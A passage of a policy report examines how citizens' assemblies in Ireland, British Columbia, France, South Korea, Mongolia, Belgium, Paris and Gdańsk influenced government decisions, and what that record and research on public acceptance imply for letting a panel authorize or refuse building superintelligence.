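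In the assembly, 64% of members supported abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66.4% of voters said yes in the referendum. The closeness of these figures is weak evidence that the assembly mirrored the public, because the two groups answered different questions and a random sample of about 100 people has a margin of error of 10 points. On whether to keep the clause in full, support for change was about 20 points higher in the assembly than among voters. Some of that gap may come from members who wanted only a small change, an option the referendum didn't offer.

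### The rest of the Irish record

Ireland has held six of these assemblies, and none was running in 2026, according to the Citizens' Assembly website. The first, the Convention on the Constitution, sat from 2012 to 2014 with 66 ordinary citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended allowing same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in May 2015, according to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015*.

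On the same day, 73.1% of voters rejected another of the convention's recommendations, to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates. Both proposals came from the same convention and went to the same electorate, so the convention's endorsement can't have decided either vote. Same-sex marriage had a large campaign behind it, while few people cared much about lowering the age limit.

Other recommendations never reached the voters. The government had promised to respond to each of the convention's reports within four months. The eighth report, which included a right to housing, went before the Dáil, the lower house, in March 2014. The Oireachtas' *Eighth Report of the Convention on the Constitution* (2017) records that a minister was still asking the Dáil to send it to a committee in September 2017. No referendum on housing had followed by March 2024.

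The referendums of March 2024 grew out of an assembly on gender equality, whose 99 members met mostly online in 2020 and 2021. The government had promised to respond to each of the assembly's recommendations and to act on them. In the Oireachtas' *Final Report on Unfinished Democracy* (2022), a parliamentary committee drafted wording for all three of the assembly's main constitutional changes. The government then wrote its own wording and put two changes to a vote. The results below come from referendum.ie's pages on the *Fortieth Amendment of the Constitution (Care) Bill 2023* and the *Thirty-ninth Amendment of the Constitution (The Family) Bill 2023*.

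| Subject | What the assembly recommended | What voters saw | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community | The state "shall strive to support" care that family members give one another | 26% |
| Family | Protect family life, including outside marriage | Recognize families based on marriage or "other durable relationships" | 32% |
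| Equality | Refer explicitly to gender equality and non-discrimination | Nothing | No vote held |

The government's version of the care clause required the state only to try to do what the assembly's version would have made a duty. *Irish Constitution*, a 2021 article in The Irish Times, had warned that ministers might agree to replace the old clause but drop the assembly's strong wording.

The defeat doesn't show that the public disagreed with the assembly. In a survey of voters for the Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024), 38% of those who voted no in the family referendum said their main reason was that "durable relationships" was poorly defined. In the care referendum, 24% of no voters said the wording was unclear. Most no voters had other reasons, and the vote count doesn't separate people who wanted a stronger duty from people who wanted no change.

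The campaign was also rushed. Voters had 13 weeks, including Christmas, between the publication of the bills and the vote, and some households received the official booklet only three days beforehand. The Electoral Commission now recommends at least 16 weeks. If an assembly approved superintelligence on strict conditions, a government could likewise soften those conditions and give the public little time to read them. To prevent this, a law could require the assembly's own text to appear on the ballot and set a minimum period for debate.

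### British Columbia: a yes from the panel and a no from the rules

British Columbia put its assembly's proposal on the ballot unchanged. Before the assembly first met in January 2004, the provincial government had promised to do this. The assembly's 160 members included a man and a woman from each of the 79 electoral districts and two Indigenous members. After almost a year of study, they voted 146–7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives.

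In May 2005, 57.7% of the province's voters agreed. The proposal won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old voting system stayed. The province voted again in 2009, and support fell to 39%.

The proposal did far better in the assembly than among voters, even when it was most popular. If 57.7% of people favor something, a random sample of 153 will practically never split 146–7. The gap must come from what members learned, from their influence on one another, or from who had volunteered. Ontario's assembly backed a different system 94–8 in 2007, but only 37% of voters supported it that October. A nearly unanimous panel is therefore a poor guide to how the public will vote, though it may still reliably show what people would think after a year of study.

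The fall in support between 2005 and 2009 is harder to explain. By the second vote, the assembly had faded from public memory, both sides had public money for their campaigns, and voters could look at a map of the large new districts. Many people may have supported the change in 2005 because they trusted the assembly or wanted something different, without knowing much about the proposed system. Or the 2009 campaign may have misled voters.

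Either way, the public's answer changed within four years. Under a simple majority rule, British Columbia would have adopted the new system in 2005, and voters could have gone back to the old one if they later turned against it. People who voted to permit superintelligence and opposed it four years later might not be able to reverse their decision. The province's 60% rule blocked a change that most voters rejected in the second vote, which is some support for requiring more than a simple majority in a referendum as well as in an assembly.

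### What "unfiltered" meant in France

In April 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised that the French climate convention's proposals would go "unfiltered" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. This was an unusually strong promise to an advisory body, and many members took it literally.

The members finished in June 2020 with 149 proposals. About a week later, Macron accepted 146 and rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. Ministries, industry groups and parliament then had a say in the accepted proposals, and some were weakened. For example, the convention had asked for an end to domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected far fewer routes.

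People who count how many proposals France enacted disagree mostly about those it adopted in part. Ministers included these and put the total at more than half. Reporterre, an environmental news site, counted only proposals adopted unchanged and arrived at about 10% in March 2021. A ban on flights with a shorter limit than proposed would count only under the ministers' method. The totals also depend on the date, because some measures were still in preparation and parliament weakened others. Neither method weighs proposals by how much they would cut emissions, so a government could score well by adopting dozens of minor ones.

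The members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals. This is a useful measure of whether they felt Macron had kept his word, but they were not neutral judges.

The French convention had no legal power and its recommendations weren't binding, but some advocates now overstate its authority. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, which proposes a global assembly on AI, says that the convention "produced binding climate recommendations". Macron's promise was political, and nobody could enforce it in court. He couldn't have made parliament pass the proposals either. When he backed a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, the two houses failed to agree on the wording and he had to drop it.

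This mistake matters for AI because people cite France as evidence that governments will obey an assembly, when it is better evidence that they will negotiate with one. A developer's lawyers could weaken a list of safety conditions roughly as the airlines' allies weakened the four-hour limit, and the government could then report that it had at least partly met most of the conditions.

### The convention on the end of life

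France's next national convention had a much narrower subject. In December 2022, 184 people drawn by lot began discussing whether the country's end-of-life law needed to change. About 76% of those voting supported some form of assisted dying. The members adopted their final report in April 2023.

Macron then promised a bill, and the government presented one a year later. The National Assembly was still debating it in June 2024 when Macron dissolved the chamber and called an election, so the bill lapsed. In January 2025 Prime Minister François Bayrou split the subject into one bill on palliative care and another on assisted dying. The National Assembly passed the assisted dying bill at first reading in May 2025, by 305 votes to 199, but the more conservative Senate still had to consider it.

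The vote in one house came two years after the convention's verdict. An election and the ordinary parliamentary timetable were enough to cause this delay, without anyone needing to reject the convention's advice. Until parliament passes a bill on assisted dying, doctors in France have to work under a 2016 law that lets them sedate some dying patients until death but doesn't let them help a patient to die.

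Delays of this kind would be frustrating but fairly safe if a panel favored building superintelligence and a ban was in force. They would be much worse if a panel wanted to stop development and no ban existed, because developers could keep working while parliament considered the advice.

### What made governments act

Governments seem more likely to act on an assembly's advice if they have committed beforehand to responding, if a party in power wants the change, and if the question is narrow. A public vote can then decide the matter. The table shows how these conditions apply to seven cases.

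| Case | Prior commitment | Government wanted the change | Narrow question | Public vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, Ireland | A response within four months | Yes | Yes | 62% yes | Enacted |
| Abortion, Ireland | A parliamentary committee to consider the report | Yes, by 2018 | Yes | 66% yes | Enacted |
| Right to housing, Ireland | A response within four months | No | No | None | No referendum by March 2024 |
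| Care and family, Ireland | To respond and to act | In weaker form | Partly | 26% and 32% yes | Rejected |
| Voting system, British Columbia | A referendum on the proposal | Officially neutral | Yes | 58% yes, then 39% | Rejected |
| Climate, France | "Unfiltered" submission | In part | No | None | Partly enacted |
| Assisted dying, France | No guaranteed result | Yes, with interruptions | Yes | None | Passed by one house in May 2025 |

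Seven famous cases can't prove much, and the conditions are hard to separate from one another because governments tend to ask narrow questions about things they are already prepared to do. Still, the government's willingness to act seems to matter most. In both clear successes, ministers campaigned for a yes vote. The right to housing had a formal commitment behind it, but no minister was pushing to carry it out quickly.

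A prior commitment helps more when it names a specific step. British Columbia promised a referendum on whatever the assembly proposed, and held one. The Irish parliament had a committee ready before the abortion votes. Macron's "unfiltered" promise sounded stronger, but it didn't specify who would draft the laws or what would happen if parliament changed them.

An assembly's answer to a narrow question is easier to carry out and to verify. Anyone can tell whether Ireland allows same-sex marriage, while people still argue about how much of the French climate program was carried out. "May anyone build superintelligence?" is also a narrow question, but answering yes with 40 safeguards would be much more like the French program.

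A public vote makes it less certain that an assembly's advice will be adopted, since voters rejected such advice in British Columbia and twice in Ireland in 2024. But when voters approve the advice, the decision doesn't rest on the authority of a hundred strangers, and it is much harder for politicians to weaken.

These conditions would favor approval of superintelligence. A government that wanted the technology for economic or military reasons would willingly act on a panel's yes, and could do so within weeks. If the panel said no, the government would have good reason to ask for further study or convene another panel. In Ireland a no was safe from this because only voters could change the constitution. When they rejected both proposals in 2024, the old clauses remained in force without any politician having to act.

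## Bodies whose decisions carry legal or political force

The Irish and French assemblies could only advise. A few governments have gone further by promising to follow a panel's decision or by giving a panel a legal role. The closest precedent for a decision on superintelligence is from South Korea, where the government asked a sample of the public in 2017 whether to finish building two nuclear reactors.

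### Shin-Gori: whether to finish two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president in May 2017 after promising to stop construction of Shin-Gori 5 and 6, two reactors on the southeast coast. They were already 28.8% complete. Kim and Bae (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation*, put the money already spent at 1.8 trillion won and compensation for cancelling at another 1 trillion.

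In June Moon announced that citizens would settle the matter. *Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021) reports that he promised to accept their decision unconditionally. In July the state-owned company building the reactors suspended work for three months. It expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* (World Nuclear News).

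A committee of nine ran the process. Supporters and opponents of the reactors could each name committee candidates they wanted to exclude. The committee surveyed 20,006 people by phone, found 5,047 who were willing to take part, and drew 500 of them by lot. According to Participedia, the draw balanced the group by gender, age and opinion on the reactors. An assembly on superintelligence might need similar opinion quotas. There was no quota for education, and according to *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021), 69% of the final group had attended university, well above the share among Korean adults.

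Of the 500, 478 came to an orientation day in September and 471 stayed to the end. They had 33 days. They received a 70-page book with one chapter written by each side. Half the copies, chosen at random, had the chapters in reverse order. They could also watch 11 video lectures. Experts checked the numbers in the book but not its other claims.

The members then spent three days together in October. In each of four sessions they heard both sides, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and put questions to the two teams, which could rebut each other. Because the groups used some of each hour to agree on their questions, an average member had less than 25 minutes to speak in them over the whole weekend, and many complained that this was too short.

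The committee surveyed members four times but did not ask for a verdict on the reactors in the second survey. The table gives the committee's figures for the other three.

| Survey | Resume building | Stop | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, by phone, August–September | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Third, start of the final weekend | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Fourth, end of the final weekend | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
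| Fourth, when members had to choose | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

*Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) reports an unweighted count of 275 to 196, or 58.4% for resuming. The official figure is probably slightly higher because the committee weighted the answers.

Support for resuming rose by more than 20 points, mostly because undecided people formed a view during the deliberation. They divided in about the same proportions as everyone else. Among people who already had a view in the first survey, in August, 57% wanted to resume, which is within three points of the final 59.5%. Some members may have changed sides in both directions without affecting the totals.

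The members also answered a broader question, on which 53.2% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted more. In *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, Isozaki (2018) thinks they chose to finish the reactors because the country couldn't switch to other energy sources immediately. A single yes-or-no question about the reactors would have hidden the majority's preference for less nuclear power. If an assembly voted to permit one AI system, a developer could present the vote as support for the whole technology.

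Moon accepted the verdict two days after the committee announced it. He had promised to stop construction, and he asked people who had supported that promise to respect the result, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. The government also published a plan to reduce the number of reactors to 14 by 2038.

### What the critics said

Both sides complained about the process. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which wanted construction to resume, said it had objected to 19 items in its opponents' chapter and that 12 of them went to the members without a correction or a note. Supporters of construction also protested when the committee asked the government to stop state research institutes from campaigning for the reactors. After winning, the society praised the members' wisdom but regretted the unverified data.

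The anti-nuclear groups had less money and fewer experts. They asked for extra seats for young people and for residents near nuclear plants, but the government refused. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) also criticizes the lack of attention to local residents. Ulsan, the city where the reactors are, has about 2% of the country's people, so a proportional sample would give it about 11 seats in 500. Superintelligence would affect everyone, but people who live near the data centers, or whose jobs AI would replace first, could make a similar complaint.

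The last presentation members heard may have affected some of their answers. Kim and Yim studied what members wanted the government to do next, and found many requests to compensate or protect local residents. The online lectures had spent only about five seconds on residents' relocation, but the opponents' closing presentation, just before the final survey, described residents who had camped in tents for years while asking to be moved. The opponents still lost, so their presentation didn't decide the vote. An assembly could reduce this effect by leaving a day between the last speech and the ballot.

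Huang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the government controlled the process. It asked about two reactors rather than nuclear power in general, and it allowed three months so that a ministry could finish its electricity plan on time. Some of their interviewees thought Moon used the panel to escape a campaign promise without taking the blame. Kim and Bae cite a newspaper report that supports this suspicion. In it, a member of the ruling camp said on 31 May, before the panel existed, that the reactors were too far along to stop and that the government would revise its promise.

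Moon therefore kept his word, but doing so may have been easy. A vote to stop would have been much harder to honor, because it would have meant writing off 1.8 trillion won. The money already spent may also have influenced the members. A developer that had built its data centers and hired its staff before an assembly met would have the same advantage, so the law should require permission before the spending starts.

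### A promise that failed in Jeju

A year later the Korean island of Jeju held a similar poll on whether to let the country's first for-profit hospital open. The hospital was finished and had cost 77.8 billion won. In October 2018, 58.9% of the 180 members voted against opening it and 38.9% voted in favor. The governor said he would respect the result as far as possible.

Two months later the governor gave the hospital a permit to treat only foreigners. The hospital sued because it wanted to treat Koreans as well, and in April 2019 the province cancelled the permit because the hospital hadn't opened on time. The cancellation gave the members the outcome they had voted for, although the governor hadn't followed their advice.

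Kim and Bae suggest three reasons for the difference between the two cases. The Shin-Gori panel had heard from all the main parties, while the hospital boycotted the debates in Jeju. The Shin-Gori verdict also partly fitted the government's aims. Finally, it avoided a large loss, whereas the Jeju hospital was threatening to claim about 100 billion won in damages if it couldn't open. All three reasons would count against an assembly that refused superintelligence, because the developers could boycott it, the government might want the technology, and the losses would be far larger than those from blocking a hospital.

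A believable promise also seems to improve the discussion. Shin and Lee (2021), in *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, compare two Korean deliberations on nuclear energy and argue that participation is more effective when members expect the government to accept the outcome.

### Mongolia: a poll that parliament cannot skip

On 9 February 2017 Mongolia's parliament passed a Law on Deliberative Polling. According to ConstitutionNet's *Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*, parliament also changed the rules for amending the constitution so that certain amendments, including those on parliament, the president and the prime minister, require a deliberative poll before parliament considers them. Parliament is then free to pass or reject the amendment, but passing it takes three-quarters of the members.

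The first national poll brought 669 randomly selected citizens to the capital, Ulaanbaatar, on 29 and 30 April 2017. Parliament adopted a large set of amendments in 2019. Participants in the poll had turned against adding a second chamber to parliament, and the amendments didn't create one.

A second poll followed in 2023. According to *Mongolia Holds Its Second Ever National Deliberative Poll*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, the Deliberative Council prepared the questions from about 600 suggestions by experts and nearly 500 from the public, and sent its recommendations to the chairman of parliament after the poll. Within months parliament amended the constitution again and increased its own size from 76 members to 126.

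Under Mongolia's law, the government can't amend certain parts of the constitution until a sample of the public has met, but it doesn't need their approval. A similar law on superintelligence would make building it illegal until an assembly had reported, and the ban would then end even if the assembly opposed building it. The delay would give the public time to react, but it wouldn't stop a government willing to wait.

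### East Belgium: citizens who choose the subject

The German-speaking part of Belgium has about 80,000 people and its own parliament. In 2019 that parliament voted unanimously to set up a permanent Citizens' Council, whose 24 members serve for 18 months. The council picks a subject and convenes an assembly of 25 to 50 people drawn by lot, who meet for several weekends and write recommendations. If they can't reach consensus, a recommendation needs four-fifths of the votes to pass.

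The assembly then publicly presents its recommendations to a parliamentary committee. The committee and the responsible minister must say whether and how they will carry out each one, and give reasons for any they reject. The council follows up on what they promised. Early assemblies dealt with the care of the sick and elderly, inclusive schooling and housing.

Parliament can still refuse everything, but it can't keep a subject off the agenda. This would matter a great deal for AI, because a government that expected an assembly to oppose superintelligence might never ask for its view. The Shin-Gori members answered the question that Moon put to them. A standing council could put the question to an assembly without waiting for the government, though this would be less useful if the only consequence of ignoring the answer were having to write a letter.

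### Paris and Gdańsk

The Paris city council wrote a permanent citizens' assembly into its own rules in 2021. In July 2024 the council adopted a bill on homelessness that the assembly had drafted. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, writes in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* that this was the first time a major political body directly passed a citizens' assembly's bill into law.

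The members began with 43 ideas. They met three times with politicians and city officials, who told them what the city already did and what it couldn't do, and together they turned the ideas into 20 measures. The members approved the final text unanimously before the council voted. Opposition parties were invited to every full session. The city promised to review progress after a year.

Drafting with officials avoids the problem France had with its climate convention, whose proposals ministries and parliament rewrote after it ended. It also gives officials a chance to talk members out of their proposals. Chwalisz thinks members and officials did share the work, though she runs an organization that promotes assemblies. If officials and developers were to draft the conditions for superintelligence with members, the members should have an independent lawyer.

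In the Polish city of Gdańsk, Mayor Paweł Adamowicz convened a citizens' assembly after floods in July 2016, and later held others on air pollution and civic participation. He promised to carry out any proposal that at least 80% of the members supported, and could decide for himself on the rest. No law required any of this, and no court could have enforced his promise.

The Gdańsk rule separates popular proposals from divisive ones, which seems sensible for local matters such as drains and air filters. It would be a bad rule for superintelligence, because a 70% vote to authorize it would return the decision to the politician instead of leaving the ban in place.

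### How much power each body had

The Democracy Levels framework, by Ovadya and colleagues, helps to compare these bodies. Its levels run from advice (level 1) through decisions that officials can veto (2) and binding decisions (3) to citizens' control of the process itself (5). The levels in the table are approximate.

| Body | What officials had to do | Could they lawfully refuse? | Nearest level |
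|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | Hold a poll before considering certain amendments | Yes | 1, with an automatic trigger |
| East Belgium | Reply to each recommendation with reasons | Yes | 1, with citizens choosing the subject |
| Paris | Debate and vote on the assembly's bill | Yes | Between 1 and 2 |
| Gdańsk | Carry out proposals with 80% support | Yes, by breaking a promise | 3 in politics, 1 in law |
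| Shin-Gori | Follow the majority | Yes, by breaking a promise | 3 in politics, 1 in law |

In the framework, citizens gain these powers in order, but the real cases don't follow that order. Mongolia has the automatic trigger of level 4 and East Belgium has some of level 5's control over the agenda, but in both places the verdict is only advice. Moon and Adamowicz let members make the final decision but kept control of everything else.

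Even at level 3, Ovadya and colleagues let an authority set aside a decision that turns out to be technically or legally impossible, if a procedure for establishing this already exists. This exception would matter if an assembly approved superintelligence on conditions that nobody could meet. It would not let an authority ignore a refusal, because it is always possible not to build superintelligence.

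They also say that an authority must commit itself publicly, fit the process into its normal work, and bind itself by legal or technical means before it can hand over a decision. Moon did the first two. An AI company might manage the third by giving an outside trustee one of the keys needed to start a training run, but it could probably build another system that didn't need that key unless the law stopped it.

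### What stands in the way of a binding verdict

Most constitutions give lawmaking power to a legislature, which can't simply give it away. Belgium's constitution requires public power to be exercised in the way it lays down, and its Council of State has long read this as ruling out binding referendums. A citizens' panel with binding powers would face the same objection.

In the United States, Congress may let others decide when a law takes effect. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal tobacco inspection begin at a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed. Two older cases, about neighbors' consent, are closer to the question of superintelligence. In *Cusack v. Chicago* (1917), the court upheld a ban on billboards in residential blocks, which the owners of most of the street frontage could lift. In 1928 it struck down a Seattle rule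 that required neighbors' consent for a home for old people, because the home was harmless and the neighbors might refuse on a whim. A court would probably find superintelligence more like the billboards, which the city could have banned outright.

Choosing members by lottery raises another difficulty under American law. The Constitution allows only the president, the courts and heads of departments to appoint federal officers. The Supreme Court has generally treated people as officers only if they hold a continuing position, so a panel that met once would be less open to challenge on this ground than a standing council.

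Compensation is also an obstacle. After Moon's government suspended plans for two other reactors, Shin-Hanul 3 and 4, the state-owned operator worried that its supplier, Doosan, would sue, since Doosan had already spent 700 billion won. Huang and colleagues report that the operator called the decision a "deferment" rather than a "cancellation". Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion over its exit from nuclear power. A developer has a much weaker claim if building was illegal from the start, which is another reason to impose the ban early. Assembly members would need the same protection from lawsuits that jurors have.

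Judges also expect public bodies to give reasons, and a secret ballot of 100 people doesn't produce any. The members could publish a report, but it might not explain why each of them voted as they did. Judges could check whether the organizers ran the lottery properly, gave members the required evidence and counted the votes correctly, without reviewing the verdict itself, much as they do with juries. The law should also specify whether developers may build while a lawsuit is pending. If building stays illegal until the case ends, a developer gains nothing by suing to cause delay, though opponents might.

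The hardest problem is that a later majority can repeal almost anything. Matsui (2020) reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in a deliberative poll held by Japan's government in 2012. The government adopted a goal of closing all reactors by the 2030s, but it lost an election that December and its successor abandoned the goal. In 2022, a new president of South Korea dropped Moon's plan to reduce nuclear power. By January 2026, 70% of respondents in a government survey wanted new plants to go ahead, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*.

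It is hard to object in principle to voters repealing the ban, since they should be able to change their minds, but putting the ban in a constitution or a treaty would at least slow a repeal.

### Pledges, replies and licences

A government that wanted to give a panel real power could use one of three methods.

| Method | If the panel says no | Who can enforce it | How a government escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
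| Advance pledge | A leader has promised not to build | Voters, at the next election | Breaks the promise or leaves office |
| Duty to comply or explain | Officials must stop or publish reasons | Courts can demand reasons | Publishes reasons and goes ahead |
| Licence that needs the panel's yes | Building stays illegal | Courts and regulators | Persuades the legislature to change the law |

A pledge is quick and needs no legislation. Moon's pledge worked within four months of his announcement. But a pledge depends on one person's word, and that person may break it if they dislike the verdict enough. It also can't bind anyone else, so a president's promise to respect an assembly on superintelligence would do little to stop a private company unless the law already banned the work.

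A duty to comply or explain fits most constitutions because elected politicians keep the decision. It works best when a government with only bad reasons for refusing would be embarrassed to publish them. But a government racing a rival state to build superintelligence could immediately answer that the rival would otherwise build it first.

Only a conditional licence would amount to authorization. The legislature would first ban building superintelligence without a licence. A developer would apply to a regulator, which would reject any application that failed its safety tests. If the application passed, the organizers would draw a panel, and the regulator couldn't issue the licence unless enough members voted yes. The regulator could still refuse after a yes vote if new evidence of danger emerged. This method has the best chance of surviving the objection about handing away legislative power,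 because the panel could only lift a ban that the legislature had written, and only with the regulator's agreement.

No country appears to have given a mini-public the power to authorize a technology, but American grand juries have a similar power in criminal law. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens drawn from the public, and prosecutors generally can't bring a serious charge unless 12 of them agree. The Constitution requires the grand jury's approval, so neither a president nor Congress can remove that requirement by ordinary means.

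In 2010, US federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to indict in 11. Part of the explanation is that prosecutors tend to bring cases they expect to win. But they also choose the witnesses, the defense has no right to present its side, and after a refusal prosecutors can usually try again with another grand jury. If a licensing law similarly let the developer run the briefing and reapply at will, the panel might hardly ever use its legal power to refuse.

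## Whether people outside the room accept the decision

A law could give a panel's verdict full legal force without persuading anyone to accept it. An assembly's members would spend months learning about superintelligence, unlike the millions of people outside it. If the members changed their minds, their views would move away from the public's, as happened with British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform.

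If an assembly approved superintelligence now, most of the public would probably disagree, without having studied the question as its members had. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a set of slides from an American polling firm, includes a January survey that asked what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans. Of the respondents, 69% thought it would be mostly harmful to people and 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial. The public could also oppose a panel's refusal if people had come to expect superintelligence to cure their diseases.

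People who get the result they wanted tend to accept it whatever the procedure. The harder test is losers' consent, which means that people who dislike a decision still think it was fair and go along with it.

Advocates of assemblies are fairly optimistic that people outside the room will accept the decision. *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* (January 2026), from People Powered, an organization that promotes participatory democracy, summarizes 66 studies from 24 countries. It reports consistent evidence that people who merely learn about an assembly come to trust the government and their fellow citizens more. But the report required only three supporting studies for each of its 19 findings, and People Powered says that good outcomes "aren't automatic". Már and Gastil's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (2021) called the evidence on the wider public inconsistent. Research on some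 kinds of assembly is also thin. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), by British researchers, found 25 academic publications on national climate assemblies from a 12-year period.

### What losers accept

The most useful experiment for a contested permission tests how people respond when a decision goes against them. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the country should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each respondent then read a fictitious account in which Ireland decided against what they wanted. In half the accounts parliament made the final decision, and in the other half voters made it in a referendum. A third of the respondents read that no citizens' assembly had taken part, a third that an assembly had recommended what they wanted, and a third that it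 had recommended the opposite.

The final decision always went against the respondent, so if the assembly had agreed with them, parliament or the voters had overruled it. The table gives respondents' average ratings from 0 to 10, calculated from the published results.

| Who decided | Assembly | Fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
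| Parliament | Overruled | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Voters | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Voters | Followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Voters | Overruled | 6.9 | 7.0 |

When parliament followed an assembly, people on the losing side were 0.8 points more willing to accept the decision than when parliament acted alone. A referendum without an assembly raised acceptance by 1.3 points, and adding an assembly raised it only slightly more. A public vote would probably do more than an assembly to get opponents of superintelligence to accept its authorization, and holding both might do slightly better still.

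People with little trust in politicians accounted for most of these gains. That is encouraging for decisions about AI, since 39% of Americans in AP-NORC's poll trusted neither party to handle it well. The effects were also about the same for people with strong and weak opinions on basic income. But a later parliament could abolish a basic income, and nobody expects one to cause human extinction. Someone who thought superintelligence might kill their children would probably care much less about whether the procedure had been fair.

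The third row of the table describes a person who opposes superintelligence, sees an assembly refuse it, and then watches parliament permit it anyway. In Ireland, acceptance was almost exactly the same when the assembly was overruled as it would have been without an assembly. But a 2023 study by van Dijk and Lefevere found that ignoring a panel's advice can leave people with a worse opinion of the process than if there had been no panel.

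Losing may be easier to accept for people who were in the room. A civic assembly in the American city of Lexington recommended a large pay rise for city council members. Pope reports in *Why isn't everyone doing this?* that one participant, Shelly Kuhl, had argued strongly against the rise but remained very enthusiastic about the method. Kuhl had been able to make her case to the people who outvoted her, but almost nobody affected by a decision on superintelligence would get that chance.

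### Whether the members seem like me

The public may care less than theorists do about choosing members by lottery. In *The right kind of participation?*, Jacobs and Kaufmann (2021) found that people considered a decision more legitimate if a mini-public had taken part than if citizens had no role, but just as legitimate if the citizens had selected themselves. Már and Gastil note that a study in Northern Ireland also found no advantage for random selection, while one in Finland found that people preferred it.

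Pow, van Dijk and Marien found in 2020 that people outside a panel tend to see its members as more "like me" than elected politicians are. This could make the panel's decision easier to accept, but "like me" may partly mean "agrees with me". Research by Pilet and colleagues suggests that people care less about random selection than about whether the panel shares their views. Lafont worried that people would defer to panels blindly. People who judge a panel by whether it shares their views aren't doing that, but they won't defer to a panel that disagrees with them.

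People care a good deal about a panel's membership when they are given figures on it. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann, 2025) reports a second Irish experiment, in which 1,308 people again read about a decision on basic income that went against them. This time parliament always made the decision, and the assembly, if there was one, always agreed with parliament. Some respondents read that the assembly closely mirrored the population. Others read that it had too many university graduates, or too many people who had initially disagreed with the respondent on the issue.

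The table shows how much each assembly raised respondents' ratings compared with parliament deciding alone. An increase of 0.17 is about 60% of a standard deviation, which is fairly large.

| Assembly | Fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many from the other side | +0.08 | +0.08 |
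| 20 points too many from the other side | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A five-point excess of members from the other side cut the benefit of holding an assembly roughly in half, and a 20-point excess eliminated it. A skew nearly that large could easily occur. If opponents of superintelligence volunteered at twice the rate of supporters, an evenly split public would produce a pool that was 67% opponents, 17 points too many.

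Germann concludes that organizers should always set quotas for people's views on the policy, which they rarely do now. These quotas are open to cheating, but the results make them look more worthwhile. Larger panels may also help, and Germann cites Goldberg and Bächtiger's *Catching the deliberative wave* for evidence that people prefer them.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem because it told respondents exactly how biased the panel was. Ireland's 2016–2018 assembly had too many middle-class and highly educated members, but the Irish media hardly discussed it. An assembly on superintelligence couldn't count on so little attention, because the losing side would have good reason to look for any imbalance and publicize it.

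### How much power people would give a panel

In both Irish experiments, parliament or the voters had the last word. A panel that could authorize superintelligence would take over part of that role, and people seem much less comfortable with this. In *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*, Goldberg (2021) showed students descriptions of citizen forums that differed in several features, including whether their powers were advisory or binding. The students wanted the forums to have minimal and clearly limited authority, and to be as representative as possible. Students aren't typical of the public, but other surveys have found similar views.

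In late 2018 Már and Gastil surveyed about 1,560 people in California, Massachusetts and the Portland area of Oregon. Only 25% said they would trust a mini-public to make decisions on behalf of the wider public, while 39% said they would not and the rest were unsure. Republicans trusted mini-publics less than Democrats did, the largest difference between any of the groups compared. Republicans might therefore be less willing than Democrats to accept an assembly's approval, even if the assembly included a proportionate number of Republicans.

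Már and Gastil told some of the Californians that a panel's members had been randomly selected, had met for four days, or had heard from independent experts, but none of these details measurably increased trust. Hearing that advocates for both sides had testified lowered trust by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, though with so many comparisons, a drop this small could be a fluke. A real drop would be a problem because balanced testimony is one of the main protections against a slanted briefing.

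Support looks much higher in the one poll figure that advocates cite about AI. One Project, which wants a global citizens' assembly to govern the technology, reports that 66% of Americans support citizen panels helping set the rules for AI. It attributes the figure to Blue Rose Research and says support is similar among Trump, Biden and swing voters. One Project doesn't give the question's wording, the date or the number of respondents. The question isn't in the slides on AI that Blue Rose Research released in March 2026, although another figure that One Project quotes is.

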